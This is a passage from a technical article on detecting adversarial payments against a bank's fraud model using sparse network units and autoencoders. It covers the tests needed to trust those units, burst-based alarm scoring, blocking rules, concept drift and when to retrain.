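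Some methods are designed to make the units themselves more consistent. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added an L2 penalty on the weights. Among units still in use after training, the share common to three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. However, in the version they examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 units in use, so the number of shared units rose much less sharply, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that a smaller autoencoder without the penalty would have learned similar units.

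*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a different training method gave better agreement across three seeds than top-k. Gerasimov and colleagues selected for recurring units more directly. They pooled units from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new autoencoder from the units that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary autoencoder. A bank could do the same by collecting the units from its 20 detectors, keeping one of each kind that recurs often, and refitting the output weights.

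### FICO's report of similar features

FICO reports more encouraging results for its own sparse networks. In the census study described earlier, the company trained dense networks, some with race and gender as inputs and some without, and then simplified them into sparse networks. According to FICO, the dense networks differed substantially in structure and weights, but the sparse networks had learned similar latent features.

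This is the closest published evidence to a stability test of FICO's units, but FICO doesn't give a similarity score or say how many networks it compared. The test was also fairly easy, because once race and gender dropped out, the sparse networks chose from the same remaining inputs. Census data contain a few strong predictors of income, such as education, while a fraud model may have a hundred inputs, many of them close substitutes. The better stability of L1 autoencoders is mildly encouraging for FICO, although the autoencoders' penalty applies to activations rather than connections.

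### Testing names against random baselines

The bank tests a name by turning it into a fixed rule, such as "amount and gap add up to at least 1.5", and then checking that rule on payments from a later month.

The usual test for autoencoders is less strict. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had a language model name each unit from up to 15 texts that strongly activated it. They then gave a second copy of the model only the name and 100 other texts, half of which activated the unit, and had it predict which ones did. The score is the percentage of correct predictions.

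Names that are too broad score too well on a balanced test. Suppose a fraud unit is active on 1% of payments, and its name fits 95% of those and 5% of the rest. The name would score 95% on a balanced test. But among 10,000 ordinary payments, it would fit 95 that activate the unit and 495 that don't, so only 16% of the payments it fits would activate the unit. The bank should also test names on payments in their natural proportions. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, add that the usual test can't easily distinguish a bad unit from a bad description of a good one.

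A high score also doesn't show that a unit represents anything the model learned. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to stay within about 37 degrees of their random starting points. The names given to these autoencoders' units scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The constrained autoencoders also did about as well as ordinary ones when the researchers changed units to edit facts in the model, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French.

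These units weren't completely random, since training could still adjust their directions and freely set when they were active. When the directions were fixed completely, the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of autoencoder. The result is better evidence against the tests than against autoencoders, and Korznikov and colleagues interpret it the same way.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting activations and had a language model name the units. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the names scored about as well as those from the trained model. In the smallest, the names from the random version scored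 worse. Many units in the random models responded to only one or a few words. Such units are easy to name accurately, but they aren't evidence of what a model has learned.

Retraining exposed this problem, even though the units' names could still score highly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random version of GPT-2, few units recurred across seeds.

This weakness is worse for two-input units. Even if a unit's two inputs and their weights were chosen at random, an analyst could write an exact rule for when it is active, whether or not it had anything to do with attacks. A naming test can catch careless descriptions, but the other tests are needed to tell whether a unit is worth describing.

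### Testing whether the models depend on a unit

To test whether the detector relies on a unit, the bank ablates the unit by fixing its activation at its average, then scores the payments again. Suppose a unit has an output weight of 1.5, an average activation of 0.06 and an activation of 0.9 on a suspicious payment. Ablating it lowers the output total by 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26. If the total was 0.5, the suspicion score falls from 0.62 to 0.32, which changes the decision if the threshold is 0.5.

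The bank should measure this on payments that activate the unit, because the average effect on all payments may be tiny for a rare attack. It should also ablate similar units together, such as the 25 amount-and-gap units in the earlier example, because removing only one may change almost nothing.

A unit's selectivity, like its contrast strength, is a poor substitute for ablation. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues removed units from image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class barely predicted how much accuracy fell without it. They also found that networks that had memorized random labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks that had learned real patterns. A detector whose accuracy collapses when a single unit is removed may therefore have memorized a few tagged payments.

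Gerasimov and colleagues used ablation to compare stable and unstable autoencoder units. They removed four times as many unstable units as stable ones, to compensate for the unstable units' lower activity, and still found a much smaller effect on both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions. This suggests that stability is a useful guide to importance. But removing rarely active units will always have little effect on average performance, and the study didn't test whether these units mattered on unusual inputs.

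Readability and importance can also diverge during pruning. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019), Frankle and Bau removed weights from ResNet-50, an image classifier, and counted the units that responded to recognizable concepts. The number neither fell nor rose much until they had removed more than 90% of the weights. FICO's limit on incoming weights is far stricter, since a ResNet-50 unit with 4,608 of them would still have about 460 after losing 90%.

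Ablating a detector's unit doesn't show that the decision model has the weakness, because the two models are separate. The bank has to test the decision model by changing payments. It can take large payments that the model scores as risky, lengthen only the gap, and see whether the scores fall. If the scores don't fall, the detector may rely on a pattern in the tags that no attacker could use. If they do, the bank still has to check the outcomes of similar real payments, since a lower score after a long gap may be correct.

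### Testing against unfamiliar attacks

A detector can learn patterns specific to one attack algorithm, as the credit-scoring networks did when they learned to recognize a fixed step size. To test for this, the bank leaves one attack method out of training, tuning and unit selection, and uses it only in the final test. If the bank trained the detector on attacks that use the decision model's gradients, it could test on attacks that only query the model's scores, or on payments that fraud analysts have altered by hand.

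The attack methods must be truly different, since similar ones tend to activate the same units. Holding out a new method can change the result completely, as it did for the one-layer version of SAEgis, the image-attack detector.

For each unit, the bank sets a threshold that 1% of ordinary payments exceed, then counts how many of the new attacks exceed it. Out of 200 successful attacks, about two should exceed the threshold for an unrelated unit. If 30 do, the unit is responding to something, but that may only be large payments or signs of alteration. The bank can check by running the original payments and failed attacks through the detector. If those activate the unit just as often, the unit isn't detecting what makes the attacks succeed.

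A bank that tags payments with FICO's probability tables has an advantage here, because every generated attack is new to its detector. It may also have confirmed cases from past investigations. These are the best test available, unless the bank has already used them to set the penalty or choose the units. Both tests assume the attacker isn't trying to avoid the detector. Small changes to an input can alter which named autoencoder units fire, so a unit that passes these tests may still miss an attacker who knows about it. Traffic also changes over time, so the bank has to repeat the tests.

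## Using the units on live traffic

Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them adversarial. Its detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Of about 5,080 alerts a day, only 80, or 1.6%, are real attacks. Units that pass every offline test can still produce mostly false alerts, because attacks are rare.

Even 100 adversarial payments per million may be too high an assumption. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, lists 17.06 million frauds among 111.05 billion card payments in 2024, or about 154 per million. If 100 of those were adversarial, they would make up about two-thirds of all card fraud. The fraud rate for remote payments, such as online purchases, is higher, at about 680 per million.

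The bank would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.008% for half its alerts to be correct while still catching 80 attacks. Counting only payments with a low decision score helps little, since most payments score low. Zoldi and Rahman therefore treat an alert as a first filter and wait for a pattern across many payments. A thief hurrying to exploit one weakness should activate the same hidden units repeatedly, while false alarms should be spread over many units and times.

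### Measuring a burst

The bank divides each unit's average activation over the last five minutes by its average over the last 24 hours. If a unit averages 0.32 over the last five minutes and 0.04 over the day, its ratio is 8.

The result depends on which payments the bank averages over. The patent application's description mentions all payments, but one of its claims includes only alerts, which are payments that the decision model scores low and the detector scores high. At a million payments a day, about 3,470 arrive every five minutes. If each attack payment has an activation of 0.95, about 1,540 of them would raise the average over all payments from 0.04 to 0.32. Alerts normally number about 17 in five minutes, so eight attack payments among them would be enough for the same increase, which makes the average over alerts better for catching small attacks.

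The average is also noisier. If only three alerts arrive in five minutes at night and one fully activates the unit, the average is 0.33 and the ratio is above 8. The bank could require a minimum number of active payments or use a longer window when traffic is light.

Averaging also limits the ratio for common units. Because S-shaped activations can't exceed 1, a unit that averages 0.3 over the day can't have a ratio above about 3.3, however heavy the attack. Summing the activations instead would remove this limit, but the totals would rise and fall with the number of payments.

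### The system score

A ratio of 8 may be extraordinary for one unit and routine for another, so the bank puts the ratios on a common scale:

q = min(max((s − T_P) / (T_R − T_L), 0), C)

Here s is the ratio, C is a cap, and T_P, T_L and T_R are percentiles of that unit's past ratios, in increasing order. If the percentiles are 2, 3 and 5 and the cap is 4, a ratio of 8 gives (8 − 2) / (5 − 3) = 3. Any ratio up to 2 gives 0, and any ratio of 10 or more gives 4. For a more erratic unit with percentiles of 2, 3 and 11, a ratio of 8 gives (8 − 2) / (11 − 3) = 0.75.

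The system score is the weighted sum of the q values, usually with every weight set to 1. If the leading unit contributes 3 and the others contribute 0.5 in total, the score is 3.5, and the leading unit accounts for 3/3.5, or 86%, of it. When the score passes a threshold, the bank ranks the contributions, and the largest count as the reasons for the alarm.

Zoldi and Rahman expect dozens or even hundreds of such ratios, including some for particular merchants, merchant types and countries. One example compares the number of suspicious payments to Kazakhstan over an hour and over a week. With 200 ratios and T_P at the 95th percentile, about ten would exceed T_P at any ordinary moment, so the bank should set the alarm threshold from the scores it sees in quiet weeks.

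Duplicate units distort the score and the ranking. If all 25 amount-and-gap units from the earlier example had a q of 3, they would add 75 to the score, and each would account for only about 4% of it. They would also fill the top of the list and hide any other pattern. The bank can avoid this by counting each group of similar units once.

### What to block

In the patent application's flow diagram, the bank stops a payment only if the decision model scores it as low risk, the detector scores it as suspicious, the system score is high and the payment matches one of the leading reasons. Elsewhere, the application describes broader blocks, in which the bank may refuse any payment that strongly activates the leading unit, or withhold approval from all payments to the country that triggered the alarm and send them to experts.

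The difference greatly affects honest customers. Suppose all 100 adversarial payments arrive in the hour after an alarm, along with about 41,700 honest ones. The leading unit is active on every attack and on 4% of honest payments, whether or not the detector flags them. All the attacks go to one country and one type of merchant.

| What the bank stops | Attacks stopped | Honest payments stopped | Share that are attacks |
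|---|---|---|---|
| Low decision score, detector alert and leading unit active | 80 | 8 | 91% |
| Leading unit active | 100 | 1,667 | 6% |
| A country that receives 1% of payments | 100 | 417 | 19% |
| A merchant type that receives 5% of payments | 100 | 2,083 | 5% |

The narrow rule raises the share from 1.6% to 91%, partly because the example concentrates a day's attacks in an hour. The example also assumes that false alarms activate the unit no more often than other honest payments do. They probably activate it more often, since the unit contributes to the detector's score. If 30% of false alarms activated it, the rule would stop about 62 honest payments and the share would be 56%. The broad rules catch the remaining 20 attacks, but they also refuse hundreds or thousands of honest payments.

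*FraudFox* (2026), a paper by Butler, Fan and Faloutsos on a system that Amazon uses to screen orders, gives a way to compare these costs. Rearranged, its rule is to investigate a payment if the probability of fraud exceeds

(c + f + mv) / ((m + d)v + f)

The payment's value is v, the profit margin is m, the share of the value lost if a fraud gets through is d, the cost of an investigation is c, and the cost of annoying an honest customer is f. Suppose m is 1%, d is 99%, c is $5 and f is $20. A $420 payment is then worth investigating if the probability of fraud is above 6.6%, and a $40 payment if it is above 42%. An ordinary alert has a 1.6% probability of fraud, which would justify investigating only payments of more than about $4,300. A payment that matches the narrow rule during a burst would be worth investigating at almost any size.

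Holding a payment for review does less harm than refusing it, but only if somebody reviews it in time. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Brazil's instant payment system, where a bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, a transfer that no analyst has reviewed by then goes through. Scheduling the same analyst hours to match when alerts usually arrive cut the share that expired unreviewed from 52% to 2%. A burst of alerts can still overwhelm the analysts, so the bank needs to decide beforehand which held payments to refuse if the queue fills up.

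Broad blocks can also be unfair in ways that the total number of refusals doesn't show. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a fraud model whose decisions shift to depend on a customer segment that is unrelated to fraud but could stand in for a protected trait. The overall refusal rate stays at 12.5%, and fraud losses barely change. A bank that blocks a country or merchant type should therefore count refusals by customer group, end the block automatically after a few hours unless someone renews it, and give customers a quick way to confirm a genuine payment.

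### Bursts without attacks and attacks without bursts

In December, many customers buy expensive gifts with cards they rarely use, which activates the amount-and-gap unit. Payday and a shop's flash sale can cause similar spikes. Almeida, writing for the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, recommends comparing the last six hours with the same period a week earlier. This accounts for daily and weekly cycles, but the bank needs last year's data to account for annual ones. Stripe, a payments company, checks whether a rush of payments comes from card testing or a marketing campaign, according to American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam*.

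Card testing, in which criminals make tiny payments to find out which stolen cards still work, supports the assumption that attackers hurry. At the peak of a surge in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. But the surge lasted from February to August, and a 24-hour average catches up with any steady level of attack within a day. The ratio then returns to 1 even if the attack continues. The bank can delay this by freezing the 24-hour average when an alarm starts and by leaving attack periods out when it updates the percentiles.

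A thief who spread the payments out evenly might never set off the alarm. If the 100 adversarial payments arrived about every 14 minutes, the short and long averages would rise together and the ratio would stay near 1. Comparing the last week with the last three months would show when the misuse began, though only after many payments had gone through. If the misuse was already present when the bank first collected its data, no ratio would reveal it. Forcing thieves to go slowly still helps a little, because it gives customers time to report stolen cards.

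The system score also can't reveal a weakness that no unit represents. An attack that uses a combination the tags missed may not activate any unit, whether it is fast or slow. The bank should therefore investigate a sample of confirmed frauds with low scores from both models, since these show where the detector needs new units.

### Drift and missing labels

Units become less useful as behaviour changes. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) points out that thieves find new methods and honest customers adopt new ways to pay, such as mobile wallets. An amount-and-gap unit might become less useful because thieves have switched methods, or because many customers now keep a spare card for large purchases, in which case it would still activate, but mostly for honest people. Self-calibrating units adjust their limits to new traffic but still combine the same inputs.

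FICO gives no live results for the method in Falcon, so the evidence on drift comes from other systems. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports monthly figures from eBay. With the threshold set to catch 80% of fraud by value, 61.27% of the value flagged by the existing model in April 2026 was fraud, compared with 19.27% in May. Qu and colleagues attribute such swings to changes in the mix of fraud, so one bad month doesn't prove that a model has decayed. A fairer test is to run the old and new models on the same month's payments.

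If a bank blocks every payment that matches a unit, it can't learn from later fraud reports whether those payments were fraudulent, because a payment that never happens can't lead to a report. Qu and colleagues trained on 2.06 million approved payments with labels and 3.91 million blocked ones without labels, using the newest risk model's scores to judge the blocked payments. Over four later months, this raised the share of flagged value that was fraud by 4.7, 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points, with thresholds set to catch 80%, 85% and 90% of fraud respectively.

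That gain is useful, but it relies on training one model with another's scores, as FICO's tags do. The bank could get real outcomes by letting through a small random share of matching payments, perhaps 2% of those under $50. At that rate, each payment let through would represent 50 similar ones in the bank's estimates. Larger payments need a different check, such as a call to the cardholder.

Labels for approved payments arrive late too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) mentions delays of 120 days or more. While it waits, the bank can monitor the inputs for changes, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this misses thieves who change their methods while keeping their payments statistically normal.

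To sort this out later, the bank should log the following for every alert and a random sample of other payments:

- the inputs as they were at the time, both scores and the versions of both models
- each unit's activation, the burst ratios and the percentiles then in force
- the action, the rule behind it and whether the payment was part of the random release
- any later fraud report, complaint or analyst's decision, with its date

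The dates matter because a payment with no fraud report after a week isn't yet a confirmed honest one.

### When to retrain

The clearest reason to retrain the detector is a change to the decision model. The tags came from the old model's scores, and the new model will have lost some weaknesses and gained others, so the bank has to score and tag its payments again. Another good reason is a confirmed attack that activated no unit, provided the bank can find or generate enough similar payments for training.

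When data changes gradually, retraining on a fixed schedule may work better than waiting for an alarm. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two in 3,933 runs with a simple linear model and a limited number of retrainings. The table gives accuracy after a change in artificial data, for models frozen between retrainings.

| When the model was retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
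|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed schedule | 0.703 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| When errors passed a threshold | 0.618 | 0.614 | 0.601 |
| When a statistical test found drift | 0.614 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| Never | 0.489 | 0.501 | 0.525 |

The threshold often used up its allowed retrainings on noise before the real change, while the statistical test often missed gradual changes. On a public set of card payments, the test used all its retrainings on false alarms in 51 of 54 settings, because fraud was so rare that the error rate fluctuated widely. Dasari assumed that labels arrive immediately. Late labels would make the alarms even slower, though scheduled retraining would also have to use older data.

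The retraining policy made almost no practical difference when the model learned a little from every case. A bank could do something similar by updating only the weights between the units and the output. The units would keep their inputs and names, and any that stopped being useful would gradually lose influence. FraudFox already updates the weights of several risk scores as labels arrive. It can give more weight to recent orders and to orders near the boundary between acceptance and investigation, where fraudsters tend to gather. Butler and colleagues show lower losses after Amazon introduced it, but in a smoothed chart without numerical values.

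During the 2022 surge, Stripe cut the time needed to launch an upgraded model from a day or two to an hour. A bank that has to retrain and rename its units during an attack will take longer, so it should use temporary blocks first.

New detectors can also be worse than the ones they replace. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy that tries each new model on part of the traffic and returns to the old one if it does badly. The results were mixed. When retraining took few resources, skipping the trial gave better results on 11 of 13 data streams, because the trial delayed useful updates. A bank can reduce the harm from this delay by having the new detector score all payments for a week or two while the old one still decides which to block. It can then compare their alerts on the same traffic, and keep the old version ready in case the new one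 starts blocking honest customers' payments.
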